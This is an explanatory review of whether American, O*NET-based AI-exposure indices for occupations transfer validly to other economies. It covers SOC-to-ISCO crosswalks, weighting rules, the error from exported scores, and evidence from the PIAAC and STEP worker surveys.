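# Do occupational AI-exposure indices transfer validly from the United States to other economies?

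## How exposure scores are built and carried abroad

An occupational AI-exposure index gives each occupation an exposure score for how much of its work artificial intelligence could perform or speed up. Governments, banks and international organisations use these indices to estimate which workers and countries the technology could affect first. The score measures what is technically possible and does not forecast job loss, because an employer may use the software to replace a highly exposed worker, may use it to get more done with the same worker, or may never buy it.

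Most AI-exposure indices score occupations using descriptions of American jobs. Researchers then combine these scores with another country's employment statistics and report the result as that country's exposure. The calculation is simple, but it relies on the substantial assumption that jobs abroad involve the same tasks as American jobs in the same occupation.

### American job descriptions and international job codes

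Exposure scores are built from the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), a database that the US Department of Labor maintains. For each of more than 900 occupations, it lists the tasks workers do (about 20,000 task statements in total), the abilities those tasks require and the conditions of work, with ratings of how much each item matters. Few countries have a comparable database. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), lists the United States, Italy and Germany among the handful with extensive and regularly updated task information. A researcher studying Peru or Vietnam can usually find out how many secretaries the country has, but not what tasks they do.

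US statistical agencies classify jobs using the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), whose detailed codes have six digits. O\*NET divides some of those codes further. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026), which compares exposure with working conditions, combines the 911 O\*NET occupations with usable ratings into 786 SOC occupations. Yu weighted every specialty within a code equally because employment figures were not available at the finer level. Some scores are therefore already averages before they are applied to other countries.

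Most other countries report employment in the international classification, ISCO-08, or in a national scheme that maps onto it. ISCO-08 has 10 major groups at one digit and 436 unit groups at four digits. It defines an occupation as a set of jobs with very similar main tasks and duties (Alcidi 2024, *Shaping Tomorrow's Workforce*). Because jobs with the same code are supposed to involve the same work, people think scores built in one country can be used in another. But ISCO-08 describes typical duties only briefly and has no counterpart to O\*NET's ratings, so nobody can check from the code alone whether the work is the same. Researchers convert SOC codes to ISCO-08 with a crosswalk, a table that links the codes of one scheme to those of the other, often many to many.

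### Two scores, step by step

Two indices account for many of the exposure scores applied outside the United States. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) introduced the older one, the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. It is based on human abilities rather than tasks.

Felten and co-authors took ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, speech recognition, translation and language modelling, from a list kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They also took the 52 abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations, such as oral comprehension and arm–hand steadiness. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform then judged, yes or no, whether each application was related to each ability. Adding up an ability's relatedness to all ten applications gives the exposure of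 that ability. An occupation's score is a weighted average over its abilities:

> AIOE of an occupation = Σ (importance × prevalence × exposure of the ability) ÷ Σ (importance × prevalence)

O\*NET supplies the importance and prevalence of each ability in each occupation, based on how the work is done in the United States. An invented occupation might need only oral comprehension, with an exposure of 6, and arm–hand steadiness, with an exposure of 2. If O\*NET's ratings give these abilities weights of 12 and 4, the occupation scores 5. In a country where the same job involves less talking and more handling, and the weights are 8 and 8, it scores 4, even though AI and the exposure of each ability are the same.

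The AIOE has no natural unit, so a score of 5 does not mean half of the work or any other fixed amount. Its creators stated explicitly that their method does not distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI helping them.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), assessed tasks instead, asking whether a language model would cut the time a person needs to complete each one by at least half. Putka, Voss and Lewis describe the procedure in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (2026). Human annotators labelled O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks, and some of the tasks. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, labelled all 19,265 tasks. Each task fell into one of three classes: not exposed, exposed to the model alone, or exposed only if someone builds more software around the model.

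An occupation's score is then the share of its tasks that are exposed, with the tasks O\*NET marks as core counting double. Tasks that need extra software get no credit in one version of the score (α), half credit in a second (β), and full credit in a third (ζ). Suppose an occupation has six core tasks and four supplemental ones, for a total weight of 16. The model alone speeds up two core tasks and one supplemental task (weight 5), and two more core tasks need extra software (weight 4). Then α is 5/16, or 0.31; β is 7/16, or 0.44; and ζ is 9/16, or 0.56.

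Unlike the AIOE, this score is a share of an occupation's listed tasks. It does not account for the hours spent on each task, so a national average does not give the share of work exposed. A core task that fills most of the week counts the same as one that takes an hour. If workers abroad do the same tasks but divide their time among them very differently, the score does not change.

Both scores also describe AI at a particular time. The AIOE covers AI before ChatGPT, with language modelling as one of ten applications, and its published file still uses the 2010 edition of the SOC. The Eloundou measure covers GPT-4-era language models, and its β gives half credit to tasks that need additional software, most of which did not exist in 2023. Putka and colleagues note that by 2025 other researchers were rating O\*NET tasks for AI agents that design their own workflows and operate other programs.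 *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that generative AI calls into question earlier assessments of who is most exposed. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, has chosen a measure that can be updated, which compares what AI systems can do in nine domains with what each occupation requires.

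When and how an index was built can matter more than the country it is applied to. In a comparison that the ILO reports, Frey and Osborne's 2017 automation scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, while the Felten and Eloundou scores have correlations of +0.54 and +0.42. An analyst who applied the 2017 scores abroad would probably warn the government there about low-paid workers, while one who used either of the later sets would warn it about better-paid workers such as accountants.

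### How common the practice is

Of the 19 core studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed, 16 used O\*NET in some way. This figure probably overstates O\*NET's use slightly, because they wrote the review for the centre that develops the database and chose the 19 as exemplars of method. But *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), which builds a separate index for Britain, also notes that existing indices mostly rely on O\*NET and treat each occupation as a uniform bundle of tasks. The ILO–NASK index, which Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues present in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), is an exception because it starts from Polish task descriptions.

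Nurski and Ruer (2024), in *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market*, attached one task-based and one ability-based set of scores to the European Labour Force Survey. Under both, jobs held by women, younger people and the highly educated were more exposed. Guarascio (2025), writing in *Economics Letters*, moved the AIOE from 774 SOC occupations to 427 ISCO-08 unit groups and then averaged those into 126 broader groups. In an unusually candid footnote, Guarascio states the assumption that AI-related abilities at work in the United States resemble those in the European Union. Most later work in this literature depends on a similar assumption.

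The US government has given exposure scores official standing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first used the Felten scores to help project employment, and later updated them with the Eloundou scores. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), released in August, sort American occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, BLS combined five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do, and two draw on observed use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The very high category contains 206 occupations.

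"Very high" means high compared with other American occupations, so the number of occupations in the top group depends on where BLS drew the line. Counting Kenyan workers in "very high" occupations shows how many Kenyans hold jobs whose titles rank near the top in the United States. That count may be useful, but it does not measure how much Kenyan work AI can do.

### The export formula and its error

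Nearly every exported estimate comes from one formula:

> exported exposure of a country = Σ over occupations (employment share in that country × US score)

What the analyst wants is the same sum with local scores, the ones that would come out if someone applied the identical method to the tasks people in that country actually do. Those scores are usually unknown. Subtracting the wanted sum from the exported one leaves the error:

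> error = Σ over occupations (employment share in that country × (US score − local score))

The error in the national figure is therefore the average gap between US and local scores, weighted by local employment. In a country with many shop assistants or farm workers, a small gap for those occupations can change the figure considerably, while a large gap for actuaries has little effect. Gaps cancel only when they are in opposite directions.

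There is another way to see what the formula leaves out. The true difference in exposure between a country and the United States has two parts. The composition effect comes from employing people in different occupations, and the within-occupation effect comes from people doing different things under the same occupation code. Written out:

> true difference = Σ (local share − US share) × US score + Σ local share × (local score − US score)

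The exported figure keeps the composition effect and sets the within-occupation effect to zero. If a study using fixed American scores reports that poorer countries are less exposed because fewer of their people work in offices, its method had already ruled out any explanation other than the mix of occupations.

A hypothetical example shows how much the error can vary. Countries A and B have the same share of workers in each occupation and differ only in the tasks those workers do.

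| Occupation | Employment share | US score | Country A's own score | Country B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Shop sales workers | 30% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Farm workers | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| National average | | 0.29 | 0.165 | 0.29 |

The American scores rank country A's occupations correctly but overstate its national exposure by about three quarters. They match country B's national average exactly, but using them to allocate retraining money there would direct it to the wrong people.

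Comparisons within one country are somewhat more reliable than comparisons between countries. If American scores are too high by the same amount in every occupation, the error cancels when an analyst compares women with men, or one region with another. Between countries, it cancels only if it is the same size in each. Nurski and Ruer's finding about women and younger workers is therefore less vulnerable to this error than a ranking of countries built from the same scores would be.

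In general, the error vanishes only if three conditions hold. First, the codes must match, so that each ISCO-08 unit group receives the score of the American occupation it actually corresponds to. Second, the tasks must match. The ILO calls the transferability of O\*NET "imperfect" because what people do under one job title varies with a country's economic structure, production methods, education levels and share of informal work. Third, the technology must be equally usable. A language model can halve the time it takes to summarise case files stored on a computer, but that saving is lost if the files are on paper in a cabinet, even though the task description is the same.

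Researchers differ on whether exposure includes usability. A strict reader could say that exposure means only technical potential, so missing computers and poor connections are obstacles to adoption rather than errors in the score. Exposure defined this way transfers more easily between countries but is less useful to a labour ministry. The apparent size of the error therefore depends partly on which definition a researcher uses.

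The US score may be a poor measure of American work to begin with, so not all of the error in a transferred score comes from the transfer. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* describes an exercise in which different AI models rated the same occupational information. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% under one model to 51% under another. Putka and colleagues also suspect a bias, because task lists leave out much of what makes someone good at a job, such as helping colleagues, and AI probably affects that part less. Such faults remain when the score is applied abroad. They also complicate any test of transfer, because two indices may disagree about Poland for reasons unrelated to the country. A clean comparison keeps the rating method fixed and changes only the description of the work.

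### Three meanings of "valid"

The validity of a US index abroad can refer to its ranking of occupations, the national level of exposure it gives, or what its scores predict. An index can be valid in one of these senses but not in another.

The *ranking* holds if occupations that score higher in the United States also score higher elsewhere. Testing this requires comparing the US ranking with one built from local information, either surveys in which workers report what they do or a task list written outside the United States. Agreement between the AIOE and the Eloundou measure is weak evidence here because, as Yu points out, both use O\*NET and so are not independent. A high correlation across all occupations is also fairly easy to get, since almost any method will rank accountants above roofers. A harder test is whether the order holds among occupations with similar scores, such as clerks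 and sales workers.

The *national level* is valid if the average calculated from exported American scores is close to the average calculated from local scores. Testing this requires local task data in the same units as the American score, for enough occupations to cover most employment. The comparison is useful because it shows the size of the within-occupation effect that the export formula leaves out. The exported scores could also get every country's level wrong but still rank the countries correctly, which would be enough for some purposes, such as deciding where to look first, but not for others, such as budgeting.

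*Prediction* is about whether high-scoring occupations abroad adopt AI more, or see their employment and pay change. Testing this requires usage logs, surveys of workers and firms, and employment records, which agreement about tasks cannot replace. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the main exposure measures and concluded that they assess whether automating a task is feasible but ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely and how fast adoption is. Evidence about adoption cannot replace evidence about what jobs involve, either. Guarascio defends the AIOE partly because it correlates strongly with actual AI adoption, which supports its use as a predictor but leaves open whether European jobs require the same abilities as American ones.

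Exposure scores are an unreliable guide to employment even in the United States. BLS puts customer service representatives and web developers in the same top exposure category, TechInformed reports, yet projects that employment will fall by 5% for the former and grow by nearly 4% for the latter by 2035. BLS warns against reading the categories as forecasts of employment, wages or adoption. In the exercise that IZA World of Labor describes, higher exposure was associated with local job losses when one AI model rated the occupations and with job gains when another did. A weak link between American scores and foreign job outcomes therefore does not, by itself, show that the scores transfer poorly. It needs to be compared with the link between the same scores and job outcomes in the United States.

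## Matching American occupation codes to other countries' codes

To apply an American exposure score abroad, researchers must decide which foreign occupation codes it belongs to. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) documents that decision in unusual detail. Its Agent Delegability Index estimates how much of each O\*NET task a worker could hand over to an AI agent, meaning a language model that can browse the web, run code and operate a computer.

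Two of Anthropic's models rated each of the 18,796 task statements in the current O\*NET at one of four levels: no meaningful role for AI, augmentation, partial delegation or full delegation. An occupation's score is the weighted share of its tasks that reach at least partial delegation. The average score, weighted by employment in 146 countries, is 35.2%, and only 2.5% of the work reaches full delegation.

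The delegation index measures a different concept from exposure, but across occupations it has a correlation of 0.93 with the Eloundou measure and 0.89 with the AIOE. All three went through the same crosswalk, which probably raises these correlations a little. We can therefore learn a good deal about the older scores from how the delegation index changes when it is converted from American to international codes.

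### The chain, step by step

The first choice, before converting any codes, is how to combine tasks into an occupation. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño multiply each task's importance by its frequency on O\*NET's seven-point scale, which runs from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task done every hour thus counts at most seven times as much as an equally important task done once a year. They call the result task time, but it doesn't measure hours. With uniform task weights, the world figure is 38.6%.

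O\*NET's current codes, from 2019, follow the 2018 edition of the SOC, but the table that leads to ISCO-08 uses the 2010 edition, so the 2019 codes must first be converted back to the 2010 ones. This conversion loses some distinctions. For example, the 2018 edition has separate codes for public relations managers and fundraising managers (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2017), but the 2010 edition had one code for both, so the conversion merges them.

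The opposite problem arises with librarians, whom the 2018 edition merged with audio-visual collections specialists, so one current task list has to serve two old codes. O\*NET has 97 occupations that correspond to more than one 2010 code, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño divide each occupation's weight equally among those codes. The equal split is arbitrary but reasonable when no better information is available. Four newer occupations, including penetration testers and blockchain engineers, have no corresponding 2010 code, so they assigned them by hand to "computer occupations, all other".

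**From O\*NET's codes to six-digit SOC codes.** This step removes the two-digit suffix that O\*NET adds for specialties and pools the specialties that share a six-digit code, much as Yu did. Two of the resulting codes were missing from the next table. One of them, surgical technologists, was matched using a neighbouring code and so was placed in "health associate professionals not elsewhere classified".

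The index converts SOC codes to ISCO-08 using a crosswalk from the Institute for Structural Research in Poland (Hardy 2016, *Occupation classifications crosswalks*). Of the 839 SOC codes in the crosswalk, 683 (about four in five) map to a single ISCO-08 unit group, though that group can still be a poor match. Another 102 map to two groups, 30 to three and 24 to four or more, with a maximum of 17. When a code maps to *k* groups, each group gets 1/*k* of the code's weight.

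Some American occupations have no close equivalent in the international classification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Crosswalk between the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08)* (2012) marks its matches for 12 SOC occupations as weak. It matches fundraisers to debt collectors, computer research scientists to systems analysts, and film projectionists to a residual group of elementary workers. The note beside most of these matches is "Nowhere else in ISCO to put this SOC."

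Other matches reflect the bureau's deliberate choices. It left out links that it considered incidental, so American property managers map only to real estate agents and property managers, even though they share some tasks with two groups of service managers. ISCO-08 has only six unit groups for supervisors, and most American supervisors outside those groups map to the most skilled workers they oversee. Supervisors of food preparation staff, for example, map to chefs and cooks, so a cook abroad gets a score that partly describes an American supervisor.

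After all the matching steps, the Agent Delegability Index covers 433 of the 436 unit groups; the other three are military. Some groups draw on exactly the same American occupations, so the 433 groups have 403 distinct task sets, and groups that share a task set must have the same score. Seven groups, including pawnbrokers and sweepers, received no tasks of their own, so the index gives them the tasks of the three-digit group above them. Excluding these seven changes the world figure only slightly, to 35.6%.

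The number of tasks per group also varies, from five to 860, with a median of 48. In a group with five tasks of similar weight, changing one task's rating can move the group's score by a fifth of the scale.

This is still far better than the mapping in Espinal Maya's earlier work, which linked SOC to Colombia's version of ISCO-08 at one digit, so that 440 Colombian occupations shared nine task sets. Surgeons and statisticians, for example, had the same task set because both are classed as professionals.

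### How the weighting rule changes a score

Suppose SOC job A has a score of 0.8 and 90,000 American workers, and job B has a score of 0.4 and 10,000 workers. The crosswalk links A to two ISCO groups, X and Y, and links B to X only. Group Y gets 0.8 because only A is linked to it, but group X could get any of three scores, depending on how the analyst combines the scores of A and B.

| Weighting rule | Calculation for group X | Score | Number of A's workers in X that would make the score right |
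|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each linked job | (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 2 | 0.60 | 10,000 |
| Half weight for A, because it has two destinations | (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 1.5 | 0.53 | 5,000 |
| Employment weights, with A's workers split evenly | (45,000 × 0.8 + 10,000 × 0.4) ÷ 55,000 | 0.73 | 45,000 |

The last column shows what each rule assumes. Halving A's weight is right only if 5,000 of A's 90,000 workers do the kind of work that belongs in X, so it is less cautious than it looks. Nobody knows the real number, because American surveys assign all these workers to A without dividing them further. Employment weights at least reflect A's larger size, although the even split is still a guess.

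Employment weights also reflect the American mix of jobs, so even a perfect count of American workers would not establish the right score for Peru. In a country where group X contains nine jobs like B for every job like A, the right score is 0.44, which is below all three scores.

The Agent Delegability Index uses the second rule, counting each American occupation once before any splitting, regardless of how many people it employs. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses the first rule, taking unweighted means whenever it moves American scores from one classification to the next. It also checks the second rule, which changes the correlation between the Eloundou measure and the ILO–NASK index across two-digit occupation groups from 0.954 to 0.957. The choice hardly matters for a comparison that broad, but it can matter a lot for group X.

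### From unit groups to the categories that countries report

The ILO's public database, ILOSTAT, has no employment figures at four digits for any country. Of the 146 countries in the Agent Delegability Index, 126 report employment at two digits and 20 at one. The analyst therefore has to average the detailed scores back up into broad groups, using a mix of jobs inside each group that the country has not published. If the analyst borrows that mix from somewhere else, the error is:

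> error in a broad group's score = Σ over its unit groups (borrowed share − local share) × score

The error is small if the unit groups have similar scores or if the borrowed mix is close to the local one. Neither condition is guaranteed. Murugan and colleagues point out that group 26 includes both lawyers and musicians, singers and composers.

At the one-digit level, the differences are larger still. Service and sales workers average 39.6% in the Agent Delegability Index, but contact centre salespersons within that group score 100%. In a hypothetical country where service and sales work makes up 30% of employment, suppose the borrowed occupational mix puts 1% of the group in contact centres when the true share is 6%. If the missing 5% are counted in occupations that score 35%, the group's score is about 3 percentage points too low and the national figure about 1 point too low. This error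 would matter little to a minister using the national figure, but one planning for contact centres would be counting only a sixth of their workers.

For high-income countries, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño borrowed the American mix. For the 93 middle- and low-income countries they used Colombia's household survey, and they describe this openly as a loan. They then tried other weights:

| Weights for unit groups inside the reported groups | World figure |
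|---|---|
| American for high-income countries, Colombian for the rest | 35.2% |
| Equal | 34.9% |
| Colombian for every country | 35.6% |
| No employment weighting of unit groups at all | 37.7% |

The first three differ by less than a percentage point. The fourth is outside the 33.9–36.7% interval around the main figure, though that interval reflects only the resampling of tasks, not uncertainty about weights. The relationship with national income also changes little with the weights. Each unit increase in the logarithm of GDP per person goes with 7.23 more percentage points of delegable work under the main weights, 7.43 under equal weights and 7.66 under Colombian ones. Changing the AI model that rates the tasks moves the world figure much more than changing the weights does.

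The result is probably stable partly because work in poorer countries is mostly farming, crafts, machine operation and elementary work. These groups all have averages between 12% and 18%, so redistributing people within them can change the result only slightly. But the test is limited because every version uses an American mix of occupations, a Colombian mix or no real mix, and none uses the actual mix in India or Ethiopia. The result changes little whichever of these assumptions is used, but all of them could be wrong for the same country.

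### Borrowing from a similar country

The ILO has a more careful way of filling in missing occupational detail. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) had survey records with four-digit occupation codes for 50 of their 135 countries. They matched each remaining country to a "donor", the most similar of those 50, using an algorithm that compared the share of workers in each one-digit occupation group, internet penetration, world region, GDP per person and population. They then assigned the country its donor's average exposure for each broad occupation group, at the finest level the country's own data allowed.

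This avoids assuming that Ethiopia differs from Colombia only in income. It also keeps the data the country does report, since the donor supplies only the occupational mix within each reported group. The scores come from the ILO–NASK index, which was built on ISCO-08, so there is no risk of error from converting American codes.

The method's weakness is that it uses broad economic variables to choose a donor for detailed occupational data. Two countries of similar size, income and connectivity may have the same share of sales workers, but many of those workers may be in contact centres in one country and at market stalls in the other. The five matching variables would not reveal this difference. A good test would be to hide the four-digit data of a country that has them, impute them from its donor and compare the results with the real data. The test could be repeated for each of the 50 countries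 in the pool.

Murugan and colleagues made the simplest choice and weighted every scored unit group equally within its two-digit group. They averaged 427 ILO–NASK scores into 40 groups and applied the averages to 141 countries. They left out nine countries that report only one-digit groups, and they have no estimates for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia for lack of usable two-digit data. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used one-digit data and accepted the extra error.

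Their choice increases coverage but reduces precision, so it suits a reader who wants a world total better than one who wants a reliable figure for one country.

*The Jagged Global Economy* uses American scores in its robustness tests, but not in its main results. Murugan and colleagues converted the Eloundou measure and a 2026 measure by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger through the SOC-to-ISCO chain, then recalculated every country's exposure with each. Across occupation groups, the two measures had correlations of 0.954 and 0.948 with the ILO–NASK scores. The national rankings agreed even more closely, with rank correlations of 0.993 and 0.990.

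Those last two numbers are less impressive than they seem, because all three calculations multiply their scores by the same employment shares, and the share of white-collar workers alone explains 91% of the variation in national exposure. Any index that scores office work well above farm work will rank countries in much the same order, even after a clumsy conversion. The tests are good evidence that the crosswalk largely preserves the ranking of countries, but weak evidence about individual occupations. The disagreements that Murugan and colleagues found were concentrated in a few occupational groups, such as information technology professionals and assemblers.

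### Matching by text instead of codes

Researchers can do without occupation codes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Markets in Developing Countries*, Carbonero, Davies and colleagues (2021) tried this for Lao PDR and Viet Nam, using the World Bank's STEP survey of the skills and work tasks of urban workers in poorer countries.

Carbonero and colleagues started with 2,069 detailed work activities from O\*NET, which an earlier American study had scored for suitability for machine learning. They compared the wording of each activity with that of 32 skills in STEP, using SBERT, a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They used the similarities as weights to transfer the American scores to the 32 skills. They could then score each worker based on the skills that the worker reported using.

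Matching by hand would have been impractical, because linking O\*NET's 52 abilities to the 32 skills would take 1,664 judgements and linking the activities would take more than 66,000. The automated version is also repeatable, and it can score a job that has no American counterpart.

Subsistence crop farming, the most common occupation among the Lao respondents, scored comparatively low on suitability for machine learning. Common occupations in Viet Nam, such as shop salespersons and textile machine operators, scored higher. Carbonero and colleagues also transferred the scores the usual way, by occupation code, and concluded that the results were too noisy to be meaningful.

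That conclusion deserves some caution, because the method both replaces the codes with text and adds what local workers said about their jobs. A difference between the two sets of scores could therefore come from noise in the codes or from a real difference in the work, and only an independent measure of the work could show which.

Text matching also produces errors, because similar sentences can describe different work. A survey question about filling in forms resembles activities in both a payroll office and a clinic, but AI may be far more useful in one than in the other. Reducing 2,069 activities to 32 skills also discards most of O\*NET's detail. The method is most attractive where the code match is bad and the survey is good, but few countries meet both conditions.

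### When matching errors cancel and when they do not

Some errors disappear when the analyst combines occupations into broader groups. In the example above, suppose X and Y belong to the same two-digit group. With employment weights throughout, that group's score is 0.76 however A's workers divide between X and Y, because all 100,000 workers end up in the group. If X and Y belong to different broad groups, the split still affects those groups' scores.

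Errors also shrink when they are unrelated to each other and spread over many occupations. If a group's score is typically wrong by 0.10, then:

> typical error in the national figure = 0.10 × √(Σ of squared employment shares)

With 40 groups of equal size, this gives 0.016. If one group has half the workers and the other 39 share the rest equally, it gives 0.051, more than three times as much. Averaging therefore reduces error much less in an economy where most people do the same kind of work than in a diversified one.

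Agriculture dominates employment in many of the poorest countries. Murugan and colleagues report that 73% of workers in Mozambique are in agriculture. In Burundi, a single two-digit occupation group (subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers) accounts for 69% of total exposure, so changing that group's exposure score by 10% would change the national figure by about 7%.

The American crosswalk and task data are also weakest for agricultural work. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics built its crosswalk, it generally treated subsistence farming like market farming, because ISCO-08 places both above farm labourers in skill. Only 193 of O\*NET's task statements, about 1%, map mainly to skilled agricultural work. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño considered this serious enough to rerun their income comparison with European skills data.

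Crosswalk error is probably a minor problem for a world total or a broad ranking of countries, provided the chain of crosswalks keeps at least two digits of the occupation code. It is a serious problem for a table of individual occupations, a small industry, or a country where one or two occupational groups dominate employment. For example, the score for debt collectors in an exported index may come partly from fundraisers, which users would need to check before relying on it.

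### Why no crosswalk can correct a difference in tasks

Every rule in this section computes a group's score as a weighted average of American scores. If the American jobs linked to a group have scores between 0.6 and 0.8, the group's score will also be in that range whatever the weights, even if the correct score for the local version of the work is 0.4. When only one American job is linked to a group, all the rules give the same score.

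Carbonero and colleagues give two examples of how tasks within the same occupation can differ between countries. German craftspeople spend part of their time teaching apprentices, while in other countries schools do that teaching. A farmer in a developing country may spend much of the day on manual field work, while an American farmer spends more of it on accounts. The occupation codes match in both cases, even though the work differs. As its creators acknowledge, the Agent Delegability Index doesn't capture such differences either, so its gap between rich and poor countries comes entirely from their different mixes of occupations.

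Differences in tasks are also less likely than matching errors to cancel out across occupations. A wrong code can make a score too high or too low. But if workers in a poorer country use computers less in most occupations, American scores will be too high in most of them, and adding more occupations will not correct the bias. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño cite research on remote work in which a measure built on O\*NET overstated how many jobs people in poorer countries could do from home, because workers there use fewer digital tools in the same occupations.

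A crosswalk could match jobs by content instead of title. A secretary in Vientiane who mostly files paper might be closer to an American file clerk than to an American secretary, and matching the secretary to the file clerk would give a more accurate score. But the analyst would first need to know that the secretary mostly files paper, which usually requires asking the workers.

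## What worker surveys show about tasks inside the same occupation

Two international surveys ask workers what they do on the job. The answers show that people in the same occupation do somewhat different work in richer and poorer countries, so American task descriptions fit some workers badly. It is harder to establish how large the mismatch is, because one survey covers mostly richer countries, the other covers poorer ones, and their questions differ.

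### Two surveys with different questions

PIAAC, the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, tests adults in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving and asks how often they do various things at work. For poorer countries there is STEP, the World Bank survey that Carbonero and colleagues used for Lao PDR and Viet Nam. Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2021), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, set out the questions from both. The main differences are these:

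| | PIAAC | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Mostly high- and middle-income | Low- and middle-income |
| People surveyed | Adults aged 16–65 | Urban residents aged 15–64 |
| Survey years | 2011–2017, and a second cycle ending in 2023 | 2012–2016 |
| A typical question | "How often do you read manuals or reference materials?" | "Do you read instruction manuals/operating manuals?" |
| Usual form of answer | Five-point scale | Yes or no |
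| Missing answers on reading | Under 1% | 38% on average |

A worker who opens a manual twice a year would choose a low point on the PIAAC scale but might answer either yes or no in STEP. Some questions also cover different activities. For non-routine manual work, PIAAC respondents report how often they use skill or accuracy with their hands, while STEP respondents report whether they drive a vehicle or repair electronic equipment.

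The missing answers are a serious problem in some countries. In the journal version of their paper, Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2023) report that 63% of answers on reading are missing in Ghana and 56% in Sri Lanka. STEP first asks whether people read anything at work and then what they read, so some of the gaps may come from people who read nothing. If so, excluding those people would make Ghanaian jobs appear to involve more reading than they do.

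STEP samples only towns, so researchers who combine the surveys usually drop skilled agricultural workers from every country and therefore cannot check farmers' scores. Countries such as Mozambique and Burundi are missing. The poorest countries in the combined data are Ghana, Kenya and Laos, which the World Bank now classes as lower-middle-income.

The two surveys share one question, whether the person uses a computer at work, and fewer than 0.1% of answers to it are missing. Researchers have therefore combined the surveys either by converting PIAAC's graded answers to yes or no, or by using the computer question to predict the other answers.

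### Routine work under the same job title

Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Technology, Skills, and Globalization*, converted workers' survey answers into task measures for 47 countries, using PIAAC, STEP and a Chinese urban survey that borrowed STEP's questions. According to the working paper behind the article, *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation* (2019, revised 2021), they chose the combination of questions and cut-offs that came closest, across American occupations, to established task measures built from O\*NET. They left out STEP's Sri Lankan survey because it had only about 650 urban workers, and the Vietnamese one because its data on skills at work were poor.

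Their main measure compares routine with non-routine work:

> routine task intensity = ln(routine cognitive tasks) − ln(average of non-routine analytical and interpersonal tasks)

Routine cognitive work includes filling in forms and being unable to change the order of one's tasks. Analytical work includes solving problems, reading professional journals and programming. Interpersonal work includes supervising people and giving presentations. Scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one among American workers.

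This is not a measure of AI exposure. A more routine job is not necessarily less exposed, since a language model can also fill in forms.

The mix of routine and non-routine work differs between countries, though the pattern depends on the occupation. Managers, professionals and technicians do more routine work in poorer countries than in richer ones. National income accounts for 44% of the variation between countries among managers, 24% among professionals and 20% among technicians. Sales and service workers show a similar pattern. For craft workers and machine operators, routine intensity is highest in middle-income countries.

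Clerical work also varies considerably between countries, but national income explains only 5% of that variation. Clerks are among the workers most exposed to generative AI, so this result weighs against correcting American scores by lowering them for every office job as national income falls.

Worker surveys can also be used to check whether the American ranking of occupations holds abroad. Lewandowski and colleagues ranked each country's two-digit occupation groups by routine intensity, once using local survey answers and once using O\*NET. The rank correlation was 0.7 to 0.8 in the richest countries and 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest. The poorest countries should be compared with the richest rather than with a perfect correlation, because surveys and O\*NET measure tasks differently even in the United States, where their routine cognitive scores correlate at only 0.55 across three-digit occupations.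 Sampling noise probably also explains some of the drop, since a STEP survey of 2,400 to 4,000 people, spread over about 40 occupation groups, leaves few respondents in each.

A further test suggests that the work itself also differs between countries. Lewandowski and colleagues calculated each occupation's scores from the American PIAAC answers and assigned those scores to workers in every country. The results were similar to the O\*NET results and unlike the results from local answers. The American and local PIAAC scores use the same measure and differ only in whose work they describe, so most of the disagreement between the O\*NET and local results must come from using American workers to represent workers elsewhere.

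The American scores misjudge street selling in some other countries. O\*NET-based measures suggest that clerical, sales and service workers in Bolivia, Ghana, Indonesia and Mexico do less routine work than managers and professionals there. Lewandowski and colleagues call this implausible and attribute it to the many people in those countries whom surveys classify as street sellers or service workers. These occupations involve a lot of interpersonal tasks in the United States but may involve fewer elsewhere. Workers surveyed locally describe the work as fairly routine.

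### How much of the gap lies within occupations

Caunedo and co-authors instead predicted STEP's task scores from computer use. Their 2023 article covers 42 countries, 33 from PIAAC and nine from STEP, and excludes agricultural workers. They split the relationship between tasks and national income into a within-occupation effect and a composition effect. The table shows the change associated with a one-log-point rise in income per person (to about 2.7 times the original level), measured in standard deviations across American occupations.

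| Type of task | Total | Different tasks in the same occupation | Different mix of occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | +0.46 | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| Non-routine interpersonal | +0.51 | +0.32 | +0.18 |
| Routine cognitive | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Routine manual | −0.41 | −0.24 | −0.20 |

The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding and a small interaction between them. The within-occupation part for routine cognitive tasks is only weakly significant.

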